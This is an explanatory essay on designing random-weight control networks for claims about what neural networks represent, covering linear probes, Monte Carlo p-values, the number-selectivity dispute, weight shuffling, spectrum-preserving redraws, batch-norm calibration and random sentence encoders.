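# Designing the right random-weight null for a representation claim

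## Representation claims and what a random control tests

A neural network is a large mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the function does a task well, such as naming the object in a photograph or filling in a missing word. People can learn almost nothing from reading the weights, so researchers look at the numbers the network computes between input and output and ask what those numbers stand for. A representation claim is a statement about what these computed numbers encode or where the encoding comes from, such as "this language model represents sentiment" or "this image model learned to represent number".

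A common check on such a claim is to run the same analysis on a network with random weights, called the random control or null, to see what score it returns without the claimed property. But "random weights" can mean many things. Some random networks keep the trained word vectors, some keep the overall size of the trained weights, and some keep only the wiring. A trained network can beat one control and tie with another. With a badly chosen control, researchers may credit training with something the input supplied, or miss learning that did take place.

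A network that processes film reviews first splits each review into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a fixed list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token. Training sets the embeddings, so they count as weights. The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by matrices of weights, applies a simple nonlinear function, such as setting negative values to zero, and passes on the results, which are called the layer's activations. The weights are fixed once training ends, but the activations change with every review.

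Suppose the network learned only to fill in missing words, and a researcher wants to know whether its fourth layer also encodes sentiment. She takes 1,000 reviews, half positive and half negative, records the layer's activations and averages them over the tokens in each review. This gives her one list of, say, 768 numbers per review. She then fits a probe, a small and usually linear model that predicts the label from the list. A linear probe multiplies each number by a coefficient, adds up the products and answers "positive" if the total passes a threshold. Fitting changes the probe's coefficients but not the network. Finally, she tests the probe on reviews she didn't use for fitting, and it labels, say, 80% of them correctly.

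### Four claims from one score

That 80% could end up as evidence for any of these:

- The presence claim: the layer's activations carry information about sentiment.
- The architecture claim: the network's wiring, without training, is enough to make sentiment readable there.
- The training claim: training put the information there, or made it easier to read.
- The use claim: the network relies on the information when it computes its output.

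The presence claim can be tested without a random network. Accuracy well above 50% on enough new reviews establishes it, even if a random network also reaches 80%. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper on statistical testing in this field, makes the same point about parts of speech. Some layers of a trained language model do no better than their random counterparts on parts of speech, but they still hold the information, because much of it can be read from the embeddings and survives a pass through random layers.

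A random network gives direct evidence about the architecture claim, because if it scores well, training was not necessary. The score may come from the input rather than the architecture, though, since the review itself contains words like "dreadful". Running the probe directly on the raw input helps separate the two.

The training claim rests on the trained network's score minus the random control's. The meaning of this difference depends on which trained weights the control keeps. It includes the contribution of the trained embeddings if the control randomizes them, but only what the later layers added if the control keeps them.

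A random network can't settle the use claim, whatever its probe score. Probing reads activations without changing them to see how the output responds, and a random network has no competent behavior to which the information could contribute. The increment can mislead in either direction. Training might make sentiment much easier to read in layer four even though the later layers don't use it, which would produce a large increment without any use. Or the trained layers might pass the word "dreadful" along about as well as random ones would, which would make the increment zero even though the network's output depends heavily on that word. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* classes this kind of error as a mismatch between the quantity measured and the claim, and gives the example of presenting linear readability as evidence that the network computes the concept.

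Testing whether a network uses a representation requires an intervention, usually ablation, in which researchers silence some units (a unit produces one of the numbers in a layer's activations) and measure the effect on performance. Results have been mixed for units that respond selectively to a category. *Deleting object selective units in a fully-connected layer of deep convolutional networks* (2020) reports that deleting *non-selective* units hurt image classification more than deleting selective ones. The selective units helped only with their own category, so their overall contribution was small, although the best networks had both kinds. But *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) cites Ukita (2018), who found that ablating units strongly tuned to edge orientation did more damage than ablating weakly tuned ones. A network may therefore not need a unit even if a researcher can read a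 category from it.

Ablation also has limits. Performance may hold up after the removal of a unit the network was using, because other pathways compensate. *Selectivity considered harmful* points out that ablating single units in a trained network can't show whether the network needed to *learn* selective units. So ablation doesn't replace the random control, which tests where the information came from.

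### Beating chance and beating a random network

When half the reviews are positive, guessing is right 50% of the time. If a probe reliably beats 50% on new reviews, the activations are related to the labels, but the accuracy alone doesn't show where that relation comes from. A probe on a random network's activations can also beat guessing, and a little algebra shows why.

If every word in the vocabulary has a fixed random vector, the vector for "dreadful" means nothing, but it is the same in every review. The average over a review of n words is then the sum, over the words w in the vocabulary, of (count of w / n) × (vector of w). A linear probe with coefficients a turns this into a sum of (count of w / n) × (a · vector of w), which is a word-counting classifier that gives each word w the weight a · vector of w. With 768 coefficients, fitting can give "dreadful" and "boring" negative weights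 and "superb" a positive one. Random layers on top of the embeddings obscure the word counts but don't erase them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shows, with 300 sentences from film reviews, that a probe on a randomly initialized BERT beats chance on sentiment.

Guessing is therefore a very weak baseline, because it doesn't use the review at all. A random network receives the whole review as input and lacks only what training would have added, so it is the relevant comparison for a claim about training.

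Statistical luck is a different problem. The "dead salmon" of the title is a fish that researchers put in a brain scanner in 2009 and showed photographs of people in social situations. Standard analyses of the time found spots in its brain that predicted the emotional content of the photographs. The researchers had tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by luck. A correction for multiple comparisons removes that error, but it doesn't remove the sentiment result in a random network when the effect is large and repeatable. Word counts really do predict sentiment, and the mistake there is attributing the result to training.

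### The Monte Carlo test

One random network gives one control score, and another draw of the weights would give a slightly different one. The remedy in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is to draw B random networks, put each through the full analysis (including fitting a new probe) and count how many reach the trained network's score. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of control scores at or above the observed score) / (B + 1)

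If the trained network were just one more draw from the same random process, its score and the B control scores would be interchangeable, and its score would be equally likely to hold any of the B + 1 ranks. It would rank first with probability 1/(B + 1) and in the top two with probability 2/(B + 1). The formula gives these same values, with ties counting against the claim. Without the 1 added to the numerator and denominator, a trained network that beat all its controls would get p = 0, which twenty networks are too few to justify.

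The test is valid for any number of control draws B, but the smallest p-value it can give is 1/(B + 1). That minimum is 0.5 with one draw, about 0.048 with twenty, and about 0.0099 with a hundred. The limit matters more when many layers are tested. With twelve layers, the simplest correction for multiple tests divides the 0.05 threshold by twelve, so no layer can pass unless B is at least 239.

Suppose the sentiment probe scores 80% on the trained network and between 66% and 74% on twenty random networks, with a mean of 70%. No random network reaches 80%, so p = 0.048. If the trained network had scored 75%, p would be the same, but the increment over the random mean would be 5 points instead of 10. Any report of the result should therefore give the increment alongside p. Testing more random networks lowers the smallest possible p but doesn't change the size of the difference. It is also better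 to give the increment in the score's own units. Some researchers divide it by the spread of the control scores, but if the random networks score nearly the same, that ratio can be huge for a difference of a point or two.

A small p-value rejects only the hypothesis that the trained network is another draw from this particular random process. Training arranges the weights in patterns, and it may also make them larger or give a few of them extreme values. Beating the control shows that one or more of these changes raised the score, but it doesn't show which unless the control held the others fixed.

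### Number-selective units

A dispute over "number sense" in image networks illustrates these distinctions. It also reveals a source of error that testing a larger number of random networks won't remove.

Nasr, Viswanathan and Nieder (2019), in *Number detectors spontaneously emerge in a deep neural network*, trained an image network on about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 object categories. They then showed it 336 images of dots, seven for each combination of sixteen numbers from 1 to 30 and three image sets. The sets controlled for appearance: one had dots of random size and spacing, one had dots with constant total area and density, and one had items of varied shape within a constant outline. For each of the 37,632 units in the final layer, the researchers ran an analysis of variance, which tests whether average responses differ between groups by more than the scatter within groups would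 predict. They called a unit number-selective if its response varied significantly with number (p < 0.01) but showed no significant effect of image set and no interaction between the two. They found 3,601 selective units, or 9.6%, whose tuning closely resembled that of neurons in monkeys. A small network given only these units' responses could judge whether two images held the same number of dots 81% of the time, against 50% for guessing.

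Nasr and colleagues described number selectivity as a by-product of exposure to natural images, which is a claim about training. They also traced it to mechanisms inherent to the visual system, which sounds more like a claim about architecture. The 81% accuracy is measured against chance, so it can't be used to tell which claim is right.

*Number-selective units can spontaneously arise in untrained deep neural networks* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2020) reported number tuning in a version of the image classifier AlexNet that had no learned arrangement of weights. *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks* (Zhang and Wu, 2020) then applied the 2019 study's test and images to the same architecture with random weights. It found that 12.8% of the units were selective, 3.2 percentage points more than in the trained network. As a Monte Carlo test with a single draw, this gives p = (1 + 1)/(1 + 1) =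 1, so the share of selective units does not support the claim that training produces number selectivity.

Some researchers concluded that number sense comes from the architecture. *A visual sense of number emerges from divisive normalization* (2022) interprets the untrained result as a sign that repeated layers of convolution (sliding small filters across the image) and pooling (summarizing small patches) can cancel out continuous properties of the picture. *Visual number sense for real-world scenes* (2023) takes it to indicate an innate mechanism tied to the network's structure.

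Zhang and Wu went further, concluding that the selective units were an artifact of using too few images. When they repeated the test on the object-trained network with more images per combination, the share of selective units fell to about 2% at 20 images and to zero at 80. The share also fell rapidly in the untrained network.

They attributed the result to the gap between 336 images and 37,632 units, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the analysis tests each unit separately and the false-alarm rate per unit doesn't depend on the number of units. If the units' responses varied from image to image independently of number and image set, about 1% of units would pass the number test by chance, and nearly all of those would meet the other two conditions. That would give about 370 units at any sample size. The original count is ten times higher than this, and a count of zero is far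 below it.

The more likely cause is the definition of a selective unit, which treats "no significant effect of image set" as if it meant "no effect". With seven images per combination, the test can easily miss a modest effect of dot size or density. With more images, the test detects that effect and the unit no longer counts as selective, even if its response to number is as strong as before. Units that ignore appearance can still pass with large samples. In a network that Zhang and Wu trained on number, using dot images made the same way as the test images, 68.4% of units were selective and about 60% still were at 100 images per combination. The small sample therefore made units that respond to a mixture of number and appearance look like detectors of abstract number.

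Comparing trained with untrained networks could not have exposed this, because the same flawed analysis identified selective units in both. A random control shows whether training was needed to get a given score, not whether the score measures number. Drawing more sets of random weights reduces the sampling error from the weights, but reducing the error from the inputs requires more images.

*Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network*, a follow-up to the 2019 study, also found many number-selective units before any training. But their preferred numbers clustered at the two ends of the range, and their average responses varied more than those of the trained network. Training may therefore have changed how units respond to number even where it didn't increase how many units were selective.

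The count of number-selective units now looks like a poor measure of whether a network represents number. *CNNs Generalize Numerosity Across Naturalistic Stimuli Without Single-Unit Selectivity* (Brandes, Groot and Alhama, 2025) used 16,000 test images of everyday objects. Selective units made up 0.39% of the final layer in a network trained to recognize objects and 0.05% in one trained to classify number, both below the 1% expected by chance. Yet the number-trained network classified sixteen numbers far more accurately than chance, while number was hard to decode from the object-trained one. The researchers suggest that number is represented by patterns of activity across many units. They also cite *Trained deep neural network models of the ventral visual pathway encode numerosity* (Chapalain, Thirion and Eger, 2024), which used photorealistic scenes instead of dot patterns. In that study,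 units selected using dot displays conveyed number no better than chance, and excluding them improved decoding. Brandes and colleagues tested no untrained network, so their result neither supports nor weakens the architecture claim.

In this dispute, "untrained" also referred to three different kinds of network. The follow-up study examined its network before training began. Zhang and Wu drew new weights from a uniform distribution between −0.1 and 0.1, which was not how the 2019 network had been initialized. Jang and colleagues took a trained AlexNet and shuffled the weights within each convolutional layer. Shuffling removed the arrangement that training had produced but kept all the trained weight values in those layers.

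## How each random control is built and what it keeps

Jang and colleagues' shuffled layers held the same weight values as the trained ones, so those values can't explain a difference between the two networks. The most useful way to describe a random control is therefore to list the trained properties it keeps.

### Fresh initialization and the initial checkpoint

A fresh initialization draws every weight again from the distribution used at the start of training. This is usually a normal or uniform distribution centred on zero, with a variance that depends on n, the number of inputs each unit receives. LeCun initialization sets the variance to 1/n, and the survey *Optimization for deep learning* (2019) explains why. If a unit's inputs are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the variance of their weighted sum equals the sum of the squared weights, which is about 1 when the weights have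 variance 1/n. Xavier initialization also takes the number of outputs into account. Kaiming initialization uses 2/n for layers with the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which sets negative values to zero.

Random weights drawn from another distribution can behave quite differently. Zhang and Wu draw weights uniformly between −0.1 and 0.1, which gives every layer a weight variance of about 0.0033. For a unit with n inputs, that equals 3.3/n when n is 1,000 but only 0.33/n when n is 100. The Kaiming rule for ReLU layers sets the variance to 2/n, so by that standard the layer with 1,000 inputs per unit amplifies its input and the layer with 100 shrinks it.

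The initial checkpoint is the set of weights from which the trained network started. The developers of Pythia, a family of open language models, publish these weights as "step 0", and Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) include them among their controls in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. An initial checkpoint is statistically like any other fresh initialization, but the trained network may resemble the specific weights it started from. In *Transfusion*, Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019) trained ResNet-50, a large image network, on medical images and found traces of the random starting patterns in its first-layer filters.

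Comparing a trained network with its own initial checkpoint accounts for any advantage the network may have inherited from its starting weights. But each trained network has only one initial checkpoint, and the Monte Carlo test needs many draws. With several training runs, researchers can instead test the paired differences between the trained networks and their initial checkpoints. Leutenegger (2026), in *Evaluation Resolution Confounds Learning-Rule Comparisons in Model–Brain RSA of Early Visual Cortex*, did this with five runs. If training had no effect, each of the five differences would be equally likely to be positive or negative. That gives 2⁵ = 32 equally likely patterns of signs, so the smallest possible one-sided p-value is 1/32, or about 0.031.

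### Keeping the size or the values of the trained weights

The usual measure of a weight matrix's size is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Heap and colleagues suggest that this norm may differ greatly between a trained model and the same model before training. A difference between the trained model and either control above could therefore come from the size of the weights alone.

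A moment-matched redraw keeps the norm of each weight matrix nearly constant. For each trained matrix, the researcher computes the mean and variance of the entries and fills a new matrix with independent normal draws that have the same mean and variance. The expected sum of squares equals that of the trained matrix, which is the number of entries times (variance + mean²). With a million entries, the new norm typically differs from the trained one by less than 0.1%. Raghu and colleagues called this construction "Mean Var" and used it as a starting point for further training, while Heap and colleagues used it as a control with no further training.

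The redraw doesn't keep the shape of the trained weights' distribution. These weights may include many values near zero and a few very large ones, whereas a normal distribution with the same variance has far fewer extreme values. Raghu and colleagues plotted both distributions for a first layer and found them quite different.

Shuffling changes only the positions of the weights, so it preserves their norm, mean and extreme values exactly. In *Many but not all deep neural network audio models capture brain responses*, Tuckute, Feather and colleagues (2023) shuffled each block of parameters across all its dimensions. *Efficient neural codes naturally emerge through gradient descent learning* used two controls, default random weights and weights shuffled within each tensor (an array holding one set of weights). The shuffled control tested whether the architecture's behaviour was specific to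 one range of weight sizes.

*Grokking From Abstraction to Intelligence* (2026) applied the same idea to a property of the weights. It measured how strongly a trained matrix concentrated on a few frequencies. Shuffling the trained values reduced this concentration to the level of random initialization, so the values could not have produced it without their arrangement.

Shuffling a convolutional layer's whole weight tensor preserves less than shuffling within each filter. The layer has one filter for each output channel, and each filter is a block of weights covering a small patch of the image and all the input channels. Shuffling the whole tensor mixes values between filters, so a filter with very large weights and one with tiny weights end up with about the same norm. Shuffling within each filter keeps that filter's norm and set of values.

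*Hierarchical Sparse Coding of Objects in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* used both kinds of shuffle and added a third that moves whole filters between channels without changing them. This third shuffle keeps every learned filter in the first layer, so the layer produces the same activations in a different order, and a linear probe on them gets the same score. The disruption starts in the second layer, where the weights still follow the old channel order. A tie between the trained and shuffled networks in the first layer would therefore be no evidence against learning there.

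### Equal norm, unequal spectrum

Two matrices with the same Frobenius norm can transform their inputs very differently. The singular value decomposition writes a matrix as W = UΣVᵀ, where the columns of V are perpendicular input directions and the columns of U are perpendicular output directions. Σ contains the singular values, together called the spectrum, which are the factors by which W stretches each input direction as it maps it to the matching output direction. Their squares add up to the squared Frobenius norm, so the norm fixes that sum but not how it is divided among directions.

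A 1,000 by 1,000 matrix of zero-mean noise with variance 1/1,000 has a largest singular value of about 2. *Pruning Deep Neural Networks via the Marchenko–Pastur Distribution* (2026) gives the formula as √g(1 + √c), where g is the variance times the number of columns and c is the ratio of the two dimensions. Both g and c are 1 here.

Suppose we now add a rank-one part of strength 10, which stretches one input direction v tenfold into one output direction u and maps everything perpendicular to v to zero. Let half its entries be +0.01 and half −0.01. These are small next to the noise, which has a standard deviation of 0.032, so they would hardly show in a histogram of the weights. But by random matrix theory, a square matrix with this noise and a rank-one part of strength θ > 1 has a top singular value of about θ + 1/θ, which here is 10.1.

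The noise contributes 1,000 to the squared norm and the rank-one part contributes 100, so the norm is √1,100, or about 33.2. Shuffling the entries doesn't change the norm, but the shuffled matrix is in effect plain noise with variance 1,100/1,000,000 = 0.0011. g is therefore 1.1, and the largest singular value drops to 2√1.1, or about 2.1. A moment-matched redraw gives the same result.

Shuffling can change the activations a lot. Before shuffling, an input of length 1 along v comes out with length about 10, while one in a typical random direction comes out with length 1.05. After shuffling, the input along v also comes out with length about 1.05. If training had aligned v with something common in the data, the control would lose the tenfold amplification of that feature despite having the same norm.

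The example depends on the rank-one entries averaging zero. If all of them were +0.01, both shuffling and a moment-matched redraw would keep the matrix's mean of 0.01. A constant matrix of 0.01s is a rank-one matrix of strength 10, so the top singular value would stay near 10.1. A control that keeps a small weight mean can therefore also keep a large singular value.

Real trained matrices somewhat resemble this example. *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices* (2022) argues that a large fraction of the weights remains random after training, and that the learned information lies in relatively few large singular values and their vectors. *Boundary between noise and information applied to filtering neural network weight matrices* (2022) also uses a simple model of the weights as random noise plus a low-rank part. The Marchenko–Pastur paper is more cautious and treats this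 split as a modelling device, since trained weights may not divide cleanly into independent noise and a low-rank signal.

A researcher can keep the spectrum by redrawing the singular vectors and leaving the singular values unchanged. Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, do this by replacing U and V with random perpendicular directions, which gives W = U_random Σ_trained V_randomᵀ. For a convolutional layer, this requires first flattening each filter into one row of a matrix. In the example above, the control would still stretch one input direction by 10.1, but that direction would be arbitrary. An input along the old v would have only about a thousandth of its squared length in the new direction, so it would again come out with a length of roughly 1.05. The control therefore tests whether uneven stretching is enough to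 produce a score when the stretched directions are unrelated to the data.

Spiridonov and colleagues also build the reverse control, which combines trained singular vectors with the singular values of a random draw. Other controls match how often each channel is active in the trained network or copy the learned settings of its normalization layers. The team measured how much of a layer's input a linear decoder could reconstruct from its output, as a share of the input's variance. In ResNet-50, this share averaged only 0.003 lower in trained layers than in random ones. Giving the random layers the trained singular vectors raised the share by 0.035, while giving them the trained singular values lowered it by 0.021 and matching the trained activity rates lowered it by 0.022. These effects may not sum to the total difference, because the controls don't test how the properties interact. Still,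 they suggest that training can change several properties whose effects on the share largely cancel out.

Random edits used as controls for edits to a trained matrix need the same care. *Spectral Tail Interventions in Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) deletes some of a language model's singular directions and compares the result with a random perturbation whose nonzero singular values equal the deleted ones. The two edits match in rank, Frobenius norm and largest singular value, but the edited matrices don't have the same full spectrum. If the deletion removes 38% of the matrix's squared norm, 62% remains, whereas a random perturbation of the same size, in directions unrelated to the matrix, raises the squared norm to about 138% of the original. The paper therefore also uses a control that rescales the edited matrix to its original norm, which for this deletion means multiplying by 1/√0.62,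 or about 1.27.

### Keeping the trained input vectors

Embeddings-kept randomization applies to networks that look up a trained vector for each token. Heap and colleagues make one version of their moment-matched redraw that redraws everything and another that keeps the embedding and unembedding matrices. The unembedding matrix turns the last layer's activations into scores for the next token.

Trained embeddings tend to place related words close together, unlike random ones. The cosine similarity between two random vectors of 768 numbers is close to zero, with a standard deviation of about 0.04, so "dreadful" is no closer to "awful" than to "teapot". A sentiment probe on a fully random network can learn that "dreadful" is negative, but this doesn't help it classify "awful" if that word was missing from the reviews used for fitting. If the network instead keeps its trained embeddings, the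 probe may generalize from one word to the other even though all the later layers are random. The difference in probe performance between these two networks estimates what the trained embeddings contribute.

Heap and colleagues also build the opposite control, which has trained weights and meaningless input. It replaces a token's embedding with fresh noise each time the token occurs, so "dreadful" has a different vector in every sentence. This removes the information about which words the text contains, so a high score would mean that the analysis finds structure where there is no text to interpret.

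### Activation scale

The size of the weights affects the size of the activations, and the effect compounds with depth. In a ReLU network without biases (constants added to each unit's weighted sum) or normalization, let each unit receive n inputs with mean square q, and let the weights be independent with mean 0 and variance s/n. The weighted sum then has variance n × (s/n) × q = sq. It is equally likely to be positive or negative, and the ReLU sets negative values to zero, which halves the mean square. The next layer therefore receives inputs with mean square sq/2.

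Each layer multiplies the mean squared activation by s/2, so 20 layers multiply it by (s/2)²⁰. With s = 1, the LeCun rule, 20 layers shrink it about a millionfold. With s = 2, the Kaiming rule, it stays the same on average. By default, PyTorch draws the weights of plain linear and convolutional layers from a uniform distribution that corresponds to s = 1/3, which shrinks the mean square sixfold per layer. PyTorch's default biases are also random, so the activations in a deep network initialized this way don't vanish, but they become nearly the same for every input.

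The effect of shrinkage depends on the analysis. An unregularized linear probe can compensate for activations a thousand times smaller with coefficients a thousand times larger. The analysis of variance that Nasr and colleagues used to find number-selective units is also unaffected, because it compares two sources of variation that shrink together. When all activations shrink by the same factor, cosine and correlation distances don't change, and Euclidean distances shrink but keep their rank order.

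Ridge regression, which penalizes the sum of squared coefficients, depends on scale if the penalty is fixed. In the example with s = 1, the typical activation after 20 layers is 1,024 times smaller, so the probe needs coefficients 1,024 times larger to make the same prediction. A penalty of 1 then acts like a penalty of about a million on activations that hadn't shrunk, and the random network could score poorly even though its activations contain the information. Standardizing the activations or choosing the penalty by cross-validation over a wide enough range removes the problem. Fixed activity thresholds and probes trained for a fixed number of steps can cause similar trouble.

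Differences in scale between units matter to more analyses than overall scale does. Tuckute and colleagues deliberately left their units unstandardized in a ridge regression, so units with larger responses had more influence on the predictions. They reported that this gave more accurate and stable results in pilot experiments. Differences in the units' average responses can matter too. Leutenegger (2026) explains in *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1 depends on a normalisation* that the correlation distance between two activation patterns changes when units have different constant offsets, because the shared profile of averages makes the patterns look more or less alike.

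In the simple ReLU network, changing s only multiplies all the activations by a constant, but in a transformer it has other effects. Attention layers average information across tokens, using attention weights that depend on scores the network computes. Very small weight matrices push all the scores towards zero, so the layer averages the tokens almost equally, while large ones can make it pick out a single token. Each layer also adds its result to its input, so small weight matrices let the embeddings pass through almost unchanged. Weight scale therefore affects what a random transformer computes, and standardizing the activations afterwards can't undo this.

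### Batch normalization and activation calibration

Many image networks contain batch normalization, which controls activation scale inside the network. During training, it takes each channel's values x over a batch of images, subtracts their mean μ and divides by their standard deviation σ. It then applies a learned multiplier γ and a learned shift β:

output = γ × (x − μ)/σ + β

The software adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid division by zero. The layer also keeps running averages of the means and variances it has computed. In evaluation mode, which researchers normally use to record activations, it applies these stored averages instead of computing new statistics, so the result for one image doesn't depend on the others in the batch.

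A newly initialized network has processed no images, so its batch normalization layers still have a running mean of 0, a running variance of 1, γ = 1 and β = 0. In evaluation mode, these layers pass their input through almost unchanged, so the random network effectively runs without normalization even though its architecture includes it. If the trained network scores differently, the difference could come from its working normalization rather than its learned weights.

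Activation calibration removes this difference. In *Evaluation Resolution Confounds Learning-Rule Comparisons*, Leutenegger ran 50 batches of images through the untrained network in training mode, with weight updates switched off so that only the running statistics changed. He used a plain average over the batches instead of the default moving average, which gives recent batches more weight. He then verified that the convolutional weights matched the originals bit for bit. He calibrated with two sets of images and at two resolutions, since the statistics depend on both. His main calibrations excluded the images he later used for evaluation.

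Copying the trained network's running statistics is a poor substitute. Suppose a trained channel has mean 5 and standard deviation 2, while the same channel in the random network has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. Normalizing the random channel with the copied statistics, with γ = 1 and β = 0, gives it mean −2.5 and standard deviation 0.25. The ReLU then sets it to zero for practically every image, so the channel carries no information.

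A researcher using a moment-matched redraw of the weights has to decide separately how to set the parameters of the normalization layers. Raghu and colleagues compared resetting them to their starting values, redrawing them with the trained means and variances, and copying the trained values. They used the reset as their default.

Recalibration also makes overall weight size irrelevant in layers followed by batch normalization. If all the weights in such a layer double, the channel means and standard deviations double too, and normalization cancels the change. A fresh initialization and a moment-matched redraw with a mean near zero then become almost the same control, and matching the trained norm makes no difference. Layer normalization, which is common in transformers, computes its statistics from each input and stores none, so it needs no recalibration.

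Data-dependent initialization, developed to make training easier, can do something similar for networks without batch normalization. Mishkin and Matas (2015), in *All you need is a good init*, start with orthonormal weight matrices, whose rows or columns are perpendicular and have length 1. They then rescale each layer's weights until its output has variance 1 on real data, working from the first layer to the last because rescaling one layer changes the input to all later ones. Krähenbühl, Doersch and colleagues (2015), in *Data-dependent Initializations of Convolutional Neural Networks*, also use data to set the weights, aiming for all units to train at about the same rate. According to *Rapid training of deep neural networks without skip connections or normalization layers* (2021), Mishkin and Matas set the average variance over a whole layer to 1, while Krähenbühl and colleagues give every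 channel mean 0 and variance 1.

For a random control, that difference can be important. *Rapid training of deep neural networks* points out that a network with the correct average variance can still treat different inputs as nearly the same. Take two inputs at right angles to each other, with a cosine similarity of 0. In a very wide random ReLU network without biases, each layer turns a cosine c into

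[√(1 − c²) + c(π − arccos c)]/π

This gives about 0.32 after one layer, 0.87 after ten and 0.95 after twenty, whatever the variance of the weights. By then, most of the variation in a layer is between channels, and these differences are almost the same for every input. They count towards the average variance, so it can equal 1 while the layer hardly distinguishes between inputs. Setting each channel's mean to zero counteracts this by subtracting the part that all inputs share.

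Calibration can also match the trained network's own statistics. For example, Spiridonov and colleagues' activity-matched control shifts the bias of each random channel until the channel is active as often as its trained counterpart. Whatever the target, the control then contains some information from the calibration data, and the matched statistics no longer count as an effect of training in the comparison.

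### What each construction keeps

In the table, "input vectors" means trained token embeddings. Image networks receive pixels, which none of these constructions change. The last two rows describe additions to another construction, so some of their entries depend on how the researcher draws the remaining weights. Researchers can also randomize a single layer and leave the others trained, or replace the whole network with a random projection, which doesn't even keep the architecture.

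| Construction | Architecture | Weight norm | Weight distribution | Spectrum | Activation scale | Input vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh initialization | Kept | Lost | Lost | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| Initial checkpoint | Kept | Lost | Lost | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| Moment-matched redraw | Kept | Nearly kept, per matrix | Mean and variance only | Lost | Not guaranteed | Lost |
| Shuffling a whole tensor | Kept | Kept, per tensor | Kept, per tensor | Lost | Not guaranteed | Lost |
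| Shuffling within each filter | Kept | Kept, per filter | Kept, per filter | Lost | Not guaranteed | Lost |
| Redrawing singular vectors | Kept | Kept | Lost | Kept | Not guaranteed | Lost |
| Embeddings-kept randomization | Kept | Depends on the draw | Depends on the draw | Depends on the draw | Depends on the draw | Kept |
| Activation calibration | Kept | Depends on the draw | Depends on the draw | Depends on the draw | Set to the chosen target | Depends on the draw |

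The entries for the initial checkpoint assume that training changed the weights substantially. Any layer that barely changed will be nearly the same in both networks, and the comparison will rightly show little learning there. The norm-preserving constructions don't guarantee that activation scale is preserved, because it also depends on how the weights line up with the data. In the spectrum example, the output for an input along v was almost ten times longer before shuffling than after.

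### Changes that alter nothing

Some operations, such as reordering the units in a hidden layer, look like randomization but don't change the network's output for any input. *Task-dependent clustering in permutation-aligned neural network weights* writes this reordering as W₀′ = W₀P and W₁′ = PᵀW₁, where W₀ and W₁ are the weights before and after the hidden layer and P is a permutation matrix. ReLU acts on each unit separately, so it gives the same values in the new order, and Pᵀ then restores the old order. A linear probe on the hidden layer gets the same score, and the number of selective units doesn't change either.

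A network permuted in this way would match the trained one in any analysis of activations that ignores the order of the units, and the match would show nothing about learning. Permuted copies are useful for checking analyses that shouldn't depend on the order. In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) gave the language model Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of small networks as text and asked what the networks did. He included both permuted copies and untrained networks. A permuted copy does the same task as the original, so a different answer would suggest that the model was relying on the arbitrary order. The correct answer does change for an untrained network, because it does no task.

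Rescaling can also change a ReLU network's weight norms without changing its function. Doubling a unit's bias and all its incoming weights, then halving all its outgoing weights, does this. The norm therefore depends on the particular weights as well as the function they compute, which is a reason to be cautious about interpreting a norm match by itself.

In a rotation control, the researcher multiplies the recorded activations h by a random orthogonal matrix Q, which preserves lengths and angles, and leaves the network unchanged. An unregularized linear probe is unaffected, because a probe with coefficients Qa on the rotated activations computes (Qa) · (Qh) = a · h, the same value as a probe with coefficients a on the original ones. Ridge regression also gives the same predictions, because rotation doesn't change the sum of squared coefficients. A penalty that favours using only a few units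 can give a different result, since rotation may spread information from one unit over hundreds.

This makes rotation a suitable control for claims about single units. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) compared each unit's activation maps with images in which people had labelled objects, parts, textures and other concepts, and counted how many distinct concepts had a matching unit. When they rotated a layer of a trained AlexNet, the count fell, although the rotated layer contained the same information. The trained units therefore matched human concepts better than arbitrary directions in the same space did. If the claim is that the layer as a whole encodes some concept, the same rotation would leave probe accuracy unchanged, and that result would not count against the claim.

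## Sentence encoders against random projections of word vectors

A sentence encoder computes one vector for a sentence from the vectors of its words. In the late 2010s, researchers often used word vectors pretrained on which words occur together in web text, and trained only the encoder. The representation claim is that the encoder learned to compose the word vectors, so that its output encodes something about the sentence that they don't already supply.

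The similarity between "dreadful" and "awful" comes from the trained word vectors, not from the encoder's training. To test a claim about the encoder, the control should therefore keep those vectors and replace only the encoder, as embeddings-kept randomization does in language models.

Wieting and Kiela (2019), in *No Training Required*, built this control in three ways. All three encoders use the same word vectors of 300 numbers each, and none has any trained weights:

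- The random projection multiplies every word vector by the same random matrix of 4,096 by 300 weights. It then pools the results over the sentence by taking the mean or the maximum of each number, with an optional ReLU afterwards. Word order makes no difference.
- The random LSTM is a recurrent network, which reads the words one at a time and updates an internal state after each. It reads the sentence in both directions, and its output depends on word order.
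- The echo state network is a simpler recurrent network whose random weights are scaled so that the influence of earlier words fades. The researchers tuned the scale and a few other settings on validation data.

They compared these with two trained encoders. InferSent is an LSTM trained on human-labelled sentence pairs to judge whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. SkipThought learned to predict the sentences before and after a given one, and took about a month to train. The comparison used SentEval, a benchmark that fits a logistic regression to the frozen sentence vectors. The table gives scores for three of the ten tasks and the mean of all ten, calculated from the published scores. Scores are the percentage correct, except for sentence similarity and one other task, which use a correlation multiplied by 100.

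| Encoder | Output size | Film-review sentiment | Question type | Sentence similarity | Mean of ten tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled word vectors | 300 | 77.3 | 81.5 | 70.5 | 79.86 |
| Random projection | 4,096 | 77.4 | 88.8 | 68.5 | 81.83 |
| Random LSTM | 4,096 | 77.2 | 86.5 | 72.4 | 81.75 |
| Echo state network | 4,096 | 78.1 | 87.9 | 74.4 | 82.71 |
| SkipThought | 4,800 | 79.4 | 88.4 | 68.9 | 82.42 |
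| InferSent | 4,096 | 79.7 | 90.8 | 77.3 | 84.52 |

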